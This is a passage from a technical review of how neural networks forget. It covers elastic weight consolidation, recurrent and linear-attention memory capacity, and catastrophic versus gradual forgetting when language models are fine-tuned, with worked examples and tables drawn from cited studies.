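Each term pulls a weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old tasks. The constant λ sets how much the old tasks count relative to the new one.

This can work perfectly in the two-weight example. The first input is (1, 0), so only the first weight affects the first answer. A strong penalty holds that weight at 1 and leaves the second free to change. The unit then learns the second example by changing the second weight to −1.732, and it answers both examples correctly.

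But this depends on the two examples needing different weights. Suppose we rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, so that the first becomes (0.707, 0.707) and the overlap is still 0.5. Both weights now matter equally to the first example, so the penalty limits changes to both equally. The unit can then retain more of the first example only by learning less of the second, even though some weights would satisfy both. A penalty that also covered combinations of weights could allow training to find them, but for 1,000 weights it would need about half a million numbers instead of 1,000.

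### When every weight is protected

Random patterns are the hardest case for EWC because they make every weight equally important. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a linear network to associate random binary patterns with binary answers and tracked the first pattern's signal-to-noise ratio. At first, the ratio fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patterns, with or without EWC. As the number of patterns approached the network's capacity, the ratio began to fall exponentially without EWC but kept following the power law with it.

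A short calculation for a linear unit with N weights explains the difference. The unit learns P random patterns, with inputs and targets of +1 or −1. Without a penalty, it fully corrects its error on each new pattern, which removes about 1/N of every older trace. The first pattern's trace therefore decays as e^(−P/N). With EWC, the importance of every weight grows in proportion to P. If the penalty strength λ is 1, the unit makes only a fraction N/(N + P) of each correction. New patterns then start with weaker traces but weaken old ones less. These effects balance exactly, so every pattern, old or new, has the same average trace, N/(N + P).

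The table applies this to a unit with 1,000 weights. It gives the chance that the unit's output has the correct sign, where guessing would give 50%.

| Patterns learned | First pattern, no penalty | Newest pattern, no penalty | First pattern, EWC | Newest pattern, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 500 | 83% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 100% | 82% | 96% |
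| 2,000 | 56% | 100% | 74% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 100% | 66% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100% | 61% | 63% |

At 500 patterns, there are still weights that would get every pattern right, so the errors on the first pattern come from forgetting it while training on later ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) roughly halves these errors. By 10,000 patterns, the unit with EWC can hardly learn anything new, and it answers old and new patterns almost equally badly.

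EWC has replaced sequential forgetting with overload. Its memory traces are equally strong, as in a Hopfield network with unlimited weights, and the ratio of signal to interference is about √(N/P) in both. The decline is gradual only because the unit has no loops to multiply its errors. The ratio follows a power law because interference grows, not because new memories replace old ones. Calling this fading memory would therefore be misleading, even though the curve has the form that Gros requires in a footnote.

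Networks can also become too rigid even without a deliberate penalty. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, call this entrenchment, the opposite extreme from catastrophic forgetting. In many networks, backpropagation multiplies each correction by the slope of the unit's response curve. The slope is close to zero when a unit is almost fully on or off, so such a unit barely changes, even if its answer is completely wrong. Patterns learned early can then have a lasting advantage over later ones. In simulations by Mermillod and colleagues, this advantage disappeared when they added 0.1 to the slope, but an earlier study found that it persisted despite a similar change.

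### Letting the protection decay

A network with EWC can continue to learn if the protection on its weights fades. In 2018, Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues proposed a version that multiplies the old importance values by a factor below 1 before adding those from a new task. Weights that mattered only for old tasks gradually become free to change again.

In the unit with 1,000 weights, suppose the factor is 0.999 for each new pattern. The total importance then levels off at the equivalent of 1,000 patterns. The unit always makes about half of each correction, and an old trace shrinks by a factor of e for every 2,000 new patterns. However many patterns it has seen, the unit gets the newest one right about 96% of the time and one from 1,000 patterns ago right about 73% of the time. Without the penalty, the figures would be 100% and 65%.

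This is the same remedy as decaying weights in a Hopfield network, except that the protection decays instead of the weights. The unit trades some accuracy on the newest patterns for longer retention of older ones, and it loses the oldest gradually. With a single decay factor, that loss is exponential.

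## How long does a recurrent network's activity retain past inputs?

A recurrent network with fixed weights can recall inputs from further back the more neurons it has, and the limit is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. In the example worked out below, a network of 1,000 neurons can recall inputs from about 100 steps back. Every new input changes the state that holds the old ones, so interference arises in the activity as it does in the weights. A network can retain traces for much longer if they fade as a power law, but a readout can't always recover a trace that still exists.

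### Two definitions that leave the rate open

Boyd and Chua's fading-memory property requires two input histories that differ only in the distant past to give nearly the same output.

*Input anticipating critical reservoirs show power law forgetting of unexpected input events* (Mayer, 2015) gives Herbert Jäger's version of the echo state property. If two copies of a network start in any two states and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states must eventually fall below any limit we choose and stay there.

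Neither property determines how fast the network forgets. Suppose the output is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its age k, and the inputs stay within fixed bounds. Weights of 0.9^k and 1/k² both give fading memory, although the first is exponential and the second a power law. Weights of 1/k do not, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a long enough run of old inputs can always outweigh the recent ones. A slow power law can therefore satisfy the condition in Gros's footnote but fail Boyd and Chua's test.

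### Adding every input to the same state

*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2018) calculates how much a single network state can hold. In one version of the network, each symbol has a random vector of N values, each +1 or −1. At every step, the network rearranges its N activities in a fixed way and then adds the new symbol's vector. This records the order of the symbols, because the vector of a symbol that arrived k steps ago has been rearranged k times.

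To read that symbol, we undo k rearrangements and compare the result with every symbol's vector. The comparison multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by N. The right symbol gets a signal of 1, and each other stored item adds random interference with a variance of 1/N. With P items in the state, the signal-to-noise ratio is N/P. (This is a ratio of variances, so it is the square of the ratio used for synapses.)

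Frady and colleagues' formula predicts that a network with 1,000 neurons and 27 possible symbols (the alphabet and a space) will recall the right symbol 85% of the time after 100 inputs, 19% after 1,000 and 7% after 10,000. Guessing would be right 4% of the time. The newest symbol is no easier to recall than the first, so recall of every symbol declines at the same rate. The decline is gradual because the readout takes a single step and its errors are not fed back into the state. Frady and colleagues call what happens when the inputs never stop "catastrophic forgetting", but accuracy does not drop suddenly, as it does in an overloaded Hopfield network. The network also lacks the echo state property, because rearranging two states never brings them closer together.

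Sparse coding, which sets most entries of the symbols' vectors to zero, reduces the signal and the interference equally, so accuracy stays the same until some vectors have no active entries left.

### Choosing how fast to forget

The network can handle an endless stream if it multiplies its old state by a factor λ below 1 before adding each new input. An input of age k then has a signal of λ^k. The variance of the interference is

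(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …)/N = 1/(N(1 − λ²)),

so the signal-to-noise ratio is

N λ^(2k) (1 − λ²).

For a given age k, the ratio is highest when λ² = k/(k + 1). With N = 1,000 and k = 100, the best λ² is 100/101 and the ratio is about 3.7, which is enough to pick the right one of 27 symbols 48% of the time. The table compares three networks of 1,000 neurons, each with the best decay for a different age.

| Best decay for | Ratio for newest input | Age 10 | Age 100 | Age 1,000 |
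|---|---|---|---|---|
| age 10 | 91 | 35 | 0.007 | practically 0 |
| age 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0005 |
| age 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The best ratio for age k is about N/(ek), so the horizon grows in proportion to N. This best value falls roughly tenfold when the age grows tenfold, but each age needs a different network to reach it, and within any one network the ratio falls exponentially with age.

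If the network could hold the latest 101 inputs at full strength and nothing older, the ratio would be 9.9 instead of 3.7. Decay reduces the ratio by a factor of about e, as it does for decaying weights.

Limiting each neuron's activity to between −κ and κ has almost the same effect as decay. The forgetting time is about two thirds of κ² steps, so doubling the limit makes memories last four times as long. Frady and colleagues found that networks with decay and networks with limited activity recall nearly equally well when their forgetting times match.

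They also measured capacity in bits. A network that starts from zero for each sequence, with inputs drawn from 27 symbols, can hold nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, about four times as much as earlier analyses suggested. At this maximum, it misreads a fair share of the symbols. With inputs that vary continuously, the total information rises toward 0.72 bits per neuron as the sequence grows and never falls, because each new input adds as much as interference destroys. Near that limit, though, each input is almost unreadable. In a network with decay, at most 0.46 of the 0.72 bits are usable, and the rest is in traces too weak to read.

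A better readout can remove much of the interference. Frady and colleagues trained a linear readout to account for overlap between stored inputs. It recovered nearly N continuous numbers accurately when the neurons had little random noise. The benefit disappeared for large alphabets, and training the input weights as well brought no further gain.

### Reservoirs at the critical point

A network forgets exponentially if every step shrinks the difference between two states by at least a fixed proportion. If each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, a difference of 0.5 falls to about 0.00001 after 100 steps. For the difference to decay as a power law, this factor must approach 1 as the difference gets smaller. For example, if each step turns a difference d into d − d³/3, then d is about √(3/(2t)) after t steps, so a difference that starts at 0.5 is still 0.12 after 100 steps and 0.012 after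 10,000.

Mayer built a network that behaves this way. It was a variant of a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal weights usually stay random while training adjusts only the output. Mayer set the scale of the internal weights to the critical point, just where they stop shrinking every difference. Each neuron's response to a total input x was

x/2 − sin(2x)/4,

which has a slope of 1 at π/2, −π/2 and other odd multiples of π/2, and a smaller slope elsewhere. Near these points a small difference shrinks by exactly the d³/3 above. Training then adjusted the weights so that expected inputs brought every neuron to one of these points. The usual response function, the hyperbolic tangent, has only one point with a slope of 1. All expected inputs would leave the network in the same state, and it couldn't tell what had come before.

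In the main test, 15 neurons learned a stream made of two sequences, ABAD and ACAE, in random order. Mayer then ran two copies of the trained network and changed the input to one of them:

- After a single symbol that broke the pattern, the difference between the copies fell roughly as 1/√t.
- When one copy received ABAD and the other ACAE, the difference vanished within five steps.
- When both copies kept receiving symbols that broke the pattern, an initial difference decayed exponentially.

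The power law therefore holds only for a rare surprise in a predictable stream. Mayer argues that a constant flow of new information makes exponential loss inevitable because the network's capacity is limited. But limited capacity doesn't require exponential loss, since information that falls as 1/k² with age k also has a finite total. The experiment compared two noise-free, almost perfectly tuned copies of a very small network. It didn't test whether a readout could identify the surprise, and even slight noise could hide the small difference between the copies.

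### Forget gates that slow down with age

In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), each unit has a memory cell, and at every step a forget gate multiplies the cell's content by a number between 0 and 1. With no new input, this number stays constant and the content decays exponentially. If the number is 0.97, about 0.2% of the content remains after 200 steps.

Chien, Turek and colleagues (2021), in *Slower is Better*, replaced this gate with one that depends on the time a since the unit last reset its clock:

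forget gate = (a/(a + 1))^p.

After a steps, the successive factors multiply to (a + 1)^(−p), a power law. With p = 0.3, the gate removes 19% of the remaining content at the first step but only 0.3% at the hundredth, and 20% of the original content remains after 200 steps. The network learns a separate p for each unit and when to reset the step count.

The main test was to reproduce ten symbols after a long delay. An ordinary LSTM with 128 units failed at a delay of 500 steps, while the new version succeeded at 1,000. An ordinary LSTM whose gates were initialized to suit the known delay also succeeded, so a power law isn't essential for the task. With the new gate, though, the delay doesn't have to be known in advance. After training, the average p was 0.41 for a delay of 200 steps and 0.19 for 500.

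The benefit was small on natural text. On one collection of English text, the average prediction error fell from 1.426 to 1.420 bits per character. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative rose from 86.8% to 88.1%, with the gain in longer reviews.

The new gate also limits how much new input a unit can admit. In the simpler form that Chien and colleagues describe, the gate that admits new content equals 1 minus the forget gate, so a unit with p = 0.3 that hasn't reset for 100 steps admits only 0.3% of each new input. In the delay task, about a fifth of the units held the symbols during the delay, while most of the others reset constantly. The network had learned which inputs to keep, so it didn't have a single power-law forgetting curve for all inputs.

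### Banks of fast and slow neurons

A network can use many fixed decay rates at once instead of changing its rate of decay. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (Sarkar and Howard, 2026) describes SITH-RNN, a network that records each feature of the input in a bank of neurons whose activity decays exponentially, with time constants spaced by a constant ratio. If a readout weights each neuron in inverse proportion to its time constant, the weighted sum falls as 1/t, by the same arithmetic as for a mixture of synapses.

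Such a bank covers long periods with few neurons. If each time constant is three times the one before, seven neurons span a range from 1 to 729 steps. But the record becomes coarser with age, so older events must be further apart to be distinguishable. *DeepSITH* (2021) describes the same kind of memory as a reservoir, because training never changes its recurrent weights.

Sarkar and Howard tested whether the network could recognise familiar sequences at a new speed. Slowing the input threefold moves its record one place along the bank, and SITH-RNN checks every place for the same pattern. They trained the network to classify sequences of 81 symbols from an artificial language whose symbols formed "words" and whose words formed "sentences". It then classified sequences slowed by up to 729 times with perfect accuracy. An ordinary linear recurrent network did well at the original speed but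 got worse as soon as the speed changed, although it had more than 2,000 times as many trainable weights.

This tests scale invariance, but not how much the network can hold. The language was small and followed fixed rules, and the experiment didn't measure how recall declines under a long stream of unrelated inputs. The power law also ends at the longest time constant in the bank.

### How training could produce slow neurons

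In SITH-RNN, the designers choose a spread of time constants. Livi (2026) asks in *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning* when training alone would produce such a spread. Livi analyzes how strongly a training error can still affect the weights through an input ℓ steps earlier. This influence limits what a network can learn about distant inputs, but it doesn't directly measure what the state retains.

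The amount of data needed to learn from an input ℓ steps back grows rapidly with ℓ if that input's influence fades exponentially. In the mildest case Livi considers, the data needed grows as one over the square of the influence. Going from 100 steps back to 200 then multiplies the data needed by about 440 if the influence falls by 3% per step, but by only four if it falls as 1/ℓ.

In Livi's model, each neuron has a time scale that drifts during training. The regular part of the weight updates pulls unusually long time scales back toward the typical range, while rare large jumps push a few neurons far beyond it. If the jumps are strong enough to balance the pull, the share of neurons with time scales near τ falls as τ^(−1−β), and the influence of an input from ℓ steps earlier falls as ℓ^(−β). If the time scales stay close together, the influence fades exponentially.

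Livi's experiments fit this account but don't show that the jumps cause the spread. A network with one trainable gate per neuron had large jumps, a pull on its slowest neurons, widely spread time scales and memory that faded slowly. A network with frozen gates still forgot exponentially when Livi added large jumps to its updates, so jumps alone are not enough to make forgetting slow. The theory assumes a very wide network late in training, when its time scales have nearly stopped changing as a group. Livi presents the jumps as only one possible cause of a power law.

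### Linear attention as a superposed memory

Some language models keep the text they have read in a state of this superposed kind. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. Ordinary attention, also known as softmax attention, stores every key and value separately. Linear attention adds them all to one matrix A:

A becomes A + v kᵀ.

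Here v kᵀ is the table of products of every number in v with every number in k. To recall a value, the model multiplies A by a query that resembles the key. *Direct access attention* (2026) points out that this is the correlation-matrix memory of 1972, an early associative memory. A is also a superposed state like Frady and colleagues' if its entries are written as one long list, with the number of entries in place of N.

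Newer models change the update in two main ways. A decay gate multiplies the old matrix by a factor g between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. State-space models such as Mamba2 use an update of this form. The delta rule instead reads what A already holds under the new key and adds only the correction:

A becomes A + (v − A k) kᵀ.

(This form assumes keys of length 1. Models usually also scale the correction by a learned factor.)

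The two inputs from the previous section show the difference. The first has the key (1, 0) and the value 1. The second has the value −1, and its key is either (0.5, 0.866) or (1, 0) again.

| Update | Different keys: first value (target 1) | Different keys: second value (target −1) | Same key: latest value (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Decay, g = 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.55 | −0.1 |
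| Delta rule | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |

The delta rule works best when the value stored under a key changes, because it replaces the old value. When two keys differ but overlap, it recalls the newest value exactly but damages the older one more. With random keys, old values fade exponentially even without a decay gate, as they do in the linear unit of the previous section.

Neither change enlarges the state. *Direct access attention* says the delta rule helps by reducing interference in the same matrix, without adding slots. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) makes the same point about both changes and concludes that only a larger state can raise the limit.

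### What happens when the state is overloaded

Recall from an overloaded state declines gradually. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained models to read random key-value pairs and return the value for each key. A model with a 1,024-entry state could return about 32 values correctly, and this number grew in proportion to state size from 256 to 4,096 entries. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs increased. At a fixed state size, adding other parameters or rearranging the state matrix made little difference.

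One pair per 32 entries is close to what random superposition allows. Each value was one of 4,096 possibilities (12 bits), so the state held about 0.38 bits per entry. Frady and colleagues' formula predicts the smooth decline and a maximum of about 40 correct values for 1,024 entries.

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports the same dependence on size and load for linear attention with a decay gate, which needed a larger state to reach 90% accuracy as the number of pairs grew. Ordinary attention stayed at 99.9% or better throughout.

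The update rule affects which tokens a recurrent model retains. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single-layer models to copy random tokens, models with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while models with the additive rule copied the first 16 slightly more accurately. Both copied nearly the same total number of tokens correctly. Larger models had to copy 4,096 tokens, and the additive and delta versions reached about 90% accuracy. A version that combined the delta rule with a separate decay gate for each channel reached only 48.5%, because many of its gates still erased stored information after training.

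### Failures that are not overload

A language model may recall little even when its state has spare capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on ordinary text and tested whether they could continue a passage they had read once. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the model with ordinary attention predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly and the delta-rule model 56%. At 4,096 tokens, the delta-rule model did hardly better than when it hadn't read the passage.

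After training on copying, the same delta-rule model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with no change in the size of its state. The earlier failure therefore came from training, which had done little to reward storing exact wording. However, copying practice also reduced the model's accuracy on text it hadn't already read from 49.4% to 22.4%. Mixing repeated sentences into normal training and giving more weight to words that depend on distant text improved recall with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

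*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes a more complete failure. Models that could store many pairs did no better than chance when they had to find a few pairs among irrelevant tokens, even though those few pairs filled only an eighth of the models' demonstrated capacity. They did equally badly no matter how far back the pairs appeared. Gradual forgetting would have left the most recent pairs easier to recall, so the models probably never learned which tokens to store. More capacity would not fix this failure, even though it looks like a collapse.

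### Protecting the important entries

*Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* presents Palimpsa, a form of linear attention that protects some entries of the matrix more than others. Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026) gave every entry a second number, its importance, which rises when the model writes to that entry. Important entries then change less. It is the same idea as elastic weight consolidation with fading protection, applied to a state that changes with every token. In outline, with g again as the decay gate, the update is

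new importance = g × old importance + (1 − g) × baseline + contribution of the current key,

new entry = (g × old importance × old entry + new association) / new importance.

Without decay (g = 1), importance would only grow, and the state would become too rigid to learn. Strong decay keeps importance near the baseline, and Palimpsa then behaves like Mamba2.

Bonnet and colleagues tested Palimpsa on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens that contained as many key-value pairs as the test allows. Protecting important entries improved average recall, and for the better of two versions the gain grew with sequence length. During training, the model first learned to forget slowly and then to distinguish important entries. Eventually, the most protected entries were about 40 times as stable as the least protected.

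Bonnet and colleagues got mixed results in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They replaced the eight Mamba2 layers that forgot most slowly, then gave the original and modified models the same further training. The table gives both models' scores on a test that requires following a chain of variable assignments through a long text.

| Length of text (tokens) | Mamba2 | With Palimpsa layers |
|---|---|---|
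| 4,000 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 8,000 | 49.7 | 24.9 |
| 16,000 | 26.0 | 22.5 |
| 32,000 | 14.9 | 24.4 |

The modified model's performance declined much less as length increased, but it started far lower. Its overall score on a broader set of long-text tasks rose only from 19.3 to 20.4. Palimpsa is also slower to run. At 760 million parameters, Mamba2 is more than three times as fast.

### Separate entries for every token

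Ordinary attention avoids this overload because each new token gets its own entry and can't overwrite an old one. In the test with irrelevant tokens, it was exact at every length. But its memory use grows with the text, and so does the computation needed to produce each new token.

A model can also fail to retrieve what it has stored. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained an ordinary attention model and a delta-rule model to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. The attention model copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens. At 8,192 tokens it had an entry for every token, but its accuracy was 3% because it had never learned to handle positions that far apart. The delta-rule model, whose state has a fixed size, was still 62% accurate at 16,384 tokens.

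## Do large language models forget suddenly or gradually?

Large language models forget both suddenly and gradually. When a model trains on new facts, it can stop answering questions about old ones correctly within a few dozen steps, yet the traces of the old facts in its weights fade much more slowly. A model that runs out of capacity also loses old knowledge gradually as it gains new knowledge, whereas an overloaded Hopfield network loses everything at once.

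Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining). They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller or more specialised set of data. Almost all the models in this research are transformers, which use ordinary attention for the current text but store lasting knowledge in weights that all facts share. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Much of it relies on invented facts, which researchers use because no model can have seen them before.

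### Running out of capacity

A transformer can store roughly two to four bits per parameter, according to estimates that Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite in *Forgetting in Language Models*. To see what happens near this limit, they fine-tuned two models with 6 million parameters each on Spanish text. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in all. By those estimates, the lightly trained model had 0.1 to 0.2 bits of storage for each token it had seen, and the heavily trained one had 850 times less.

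During fine-tuning, a penalty discouraged both models from changing their predictions on text similar to their pretraining data. The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model lost more English as it learned more Spanish. Adjusting the penalty could reduce this loss only by reducing how much Spanish the model learned.

This loss seems to come from overload, not from the order of training. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on both languages together until it stopped improving, it still couldn't do well at both. The overload produced a smooth trade-off without a collapse. One possible reason is that a transformer passes each token through its layers only once, so errors don't circulate and multiply as they do in a Hopfield network.

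Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that predicted the pretraining text equally well. With a strong penalty, models that were too small or had trained for too long never reached the target level of Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, all the models reached it but forgot a great deal of English. This could matter because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to get good performance from a model that is cheap to run.

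Marek and colleagues inferred their models' spare capacity from model size and prediction error, without measuring how much information the models had stored. Most of the models had at most 46 million parameters.

### Replaying text the model writes itself

Replay can prevent most forgetting when a model has capacity to spare, but the original training data are often secret or too large to keep. A language model can generate similar text to use instead. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sampled text from it, and penalised the new model when its predictions on that text differed from the frozen copy's. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this method penalises changes in the model's output rather than its weights.

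They tried the idea in several settings:

- A model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, it completely lost each earlier task. With text of its own as replay, it forgot nothing.
- A model with 205 million parameters trained on general text and then on mathematics. The penalty reduced forgetting about equally well with real and self-generated text.
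- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a public chat model with about a billion parameters, learned to write code in the hardware language Verilog. The penalty almost eliminated its losses on tests of science and general knowledge.

The chat model could produce suitable replay text from only the marker that begins a document. Text from another model's training data worked as well if the penalty compared the new model's predictions with the old one's. Training on that text as if it were new data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn a second unfamiliar source.

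A lower learning rate, which makes weight changes smaller, also reduced forgetting during fine-tuning. But at low rates, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps the model needs, and below a certain point, lowering the rate doesn't reduce forgetting any further. Replay allowed fast training at a high learning rate with little forgetting. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced forgetting. These comparisons used the 6-million-parameter models and a single new task, so they don't show whether replay would work as well over a long series of tasks.

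### Twenty facts in a row

How much a model remembers of earlier facts depends heavily on how it learns later ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* by teaching Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twenty invented facts one at a time. One was that the metal Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. Most of the training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The researchers merged these into the model after each fact.

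The experiment compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions were new. For example, the model had to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. Strict accuracy counted only answers that reached exactly the right conclusion.

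After the twentieth fact, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Varied examples might help a model remember more because it learns each fact better, or because they do less damage to the facts it already knows. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one of 24 original facts, then the same ten later facts, and tested it on the original. They varied the training on the original fact independently of the training on the later facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact.

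| Training for the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 percentage points on average, but doing so for the original fact made no clear difference. Storing the original fact better at the start therefore didn't protect it. Similarly, training simpler networks longer on an old task doesn't make them forget it more slowly.

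The reason for the difference is less certain. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, so the size of the change may matter more than the variety of the examples. They also tried to keep successive updates from overlapping by making each new set of LoRA weights respond to different directions of the input. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

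Facts left traces even when the model could no longer use them. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability that the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases among the facts trained as repeated statements, the model failed every question after the twentieth fact, but a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained something from a fact learned later. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues' recurrent network failed similarly, recalling a recent memory when cued with an old one.

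This is only indirect evidence that the facts survived, because it relies on one sentence per fact and the researchers didn't try to recover the lost answers. The model had also become worse at other tasks. Even with varied examples, its average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty facts.

### When old facts come back

A model can recover old facts without seeing them again, which is stronger evidence that they were still stored. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on biographies of 4,000 invented people that included facts such as birthplace and employer. They split the possible answers to each question into two halves, giving people in group A answers from one half and people in group B answers from the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came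 from group B's half.

In a transformer with the standard types of layer, recall of the facts about group A collapsed to 53% within 30 steps, recovered to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined to 75%. Recall of the facts about group B barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly to 94% after 1,000 steps, without collapsing first.

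The model still contained the facts about group A when recall was lowest. For 97% of them, the right answer still ranked first within group A's half of the answers, but answers from the other half often ranked higher. In a transformer with only attention layers, recall dropped to 12%, yet 86% of the right answers still ranked first within their half.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a minimal model. Questions about different people's birthplaces have nearly the same wording, so the network represents them in similar ways. In the minimal model, each question is a list of numbers of length 1, and any two questions have an overlap of about c. As in the example with two weights, correcting the answer to one question changes the answers to others in proportion to their overlap. Each old fact has a hidden state, the list of numbers from which the last layer works out the answer.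 During fine-tuning, this state changes at a rate of about

−c × (average error on the new facts).

All the old facts therefore move in the same direction, toward the half of the answers that the new facts use, and this common shift causes the collapse. The model takes longer to learn what is specific to each new fact, because with n new facts, each one's own correction has a weight of only 1/n. In the simulations, c was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared part of the error had 64 times as much weight as an individual correction.

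Normalisation causes the recovery. A transformer rescales its hidden states to a fixed length, so as the common shift grows, the part of the state that identifies an individual fact has to shrink. If s is the length of the shift and σ the length of the individual part, the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σ · g_shared − s · g_own.

Here g_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's present predictions, and g_own measures the same thing for the individual parts. The process has three steps:

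1. At first, the shared direction helps by moving predictions into the right half, so g_shared is positive. The individual parts point to wrong answers, so g_own is negative. Both terms make the shift grow.
2. Once the predictions are in the right half, the shared direction can't improve them further, and g_shared falls to about zero.
3. When the model has learned the new facts individually, g_own becomes positive. The shift now weakens the very parts that give the right answers, so training reduces it, and the old facts become readable again.

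Without normalisation, the minimal model never recovers. The later erosion instead occurs because each new fact also pushes each old one in a slightly different direction, and training never reverses these small displacements.

Interventions support this account. In the transformer with standard layers, subtracting the average change in the old facts' outputs raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%. Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a public language model with a billion parameters, on 422 real facts, of which it initially recalled 87%. They fine-tuned it either on invented people or on real products and their manufacturers. At several points, they removed the strongest direction from each weight matrix's total change since fine-tuning began.

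| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled, direction removed | New facts recalled | New facts recalled, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model forget some of its new facts, but it did more than undo part of the training. With real products, the edited model knew 34% of the new facts and recalled 88% of the old ones. The unedited model recalled 73% of the old ones at the point in training when it knew as many new facts.

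Old facts came back without any edit only when the new facts were about invented people. With facts about products, the type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction keeps helping the model and training does not reverse the shift. Recovery without an edit may therefore be uncommon outside the laboratory. Palit and colleagues also chose new answers that began differently from all the old ones, which favours a common shift, and they expect weaker recovery with real data.

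Replaying a few old facts protects the others from the collapse but does little to prevent erosion. In the minimal model, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the rest from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

### Fast changes in output, slow changes inside

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what a model produces and what it still represents. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules if an earlier part of the sequence used them. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

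Halving the learning rate doubles the time until the output changes, but quadruples the time until the internal representation does. The output changes because many updates push it in the same direction, so its total change is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Random variation between updates moves the representation in a random walk, which needs four times as many steps to cover the same distance when each step is half as long.

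Shrinking the weights during training sped up the slow loss, while pulling them toward their original values delayed or prevented it. Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model that had learned two natural languages and was then trained on only one.

### Does forgetting in pretraining follow a power law?

The best-known claim that language models forget according to a power law comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted invented passages, such as an account of a government of Mars, into the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Training on each passage raised the log-probability that the model assigned to its key words, and the gain shrank as training continued on other text.

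The remaining share of the gain fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues describe this as a power law, but the gain itself declines logarithmically. If 80% of the gain remains after 10 steps and 60% after 100, a logarithmic decline subtracts another 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in steps, leaving 40% after 1,000 steps and nothing after 100,000. A power law would instead multiply the remaining share by three-quarters each time, leaving 45% and about 25% at those points.

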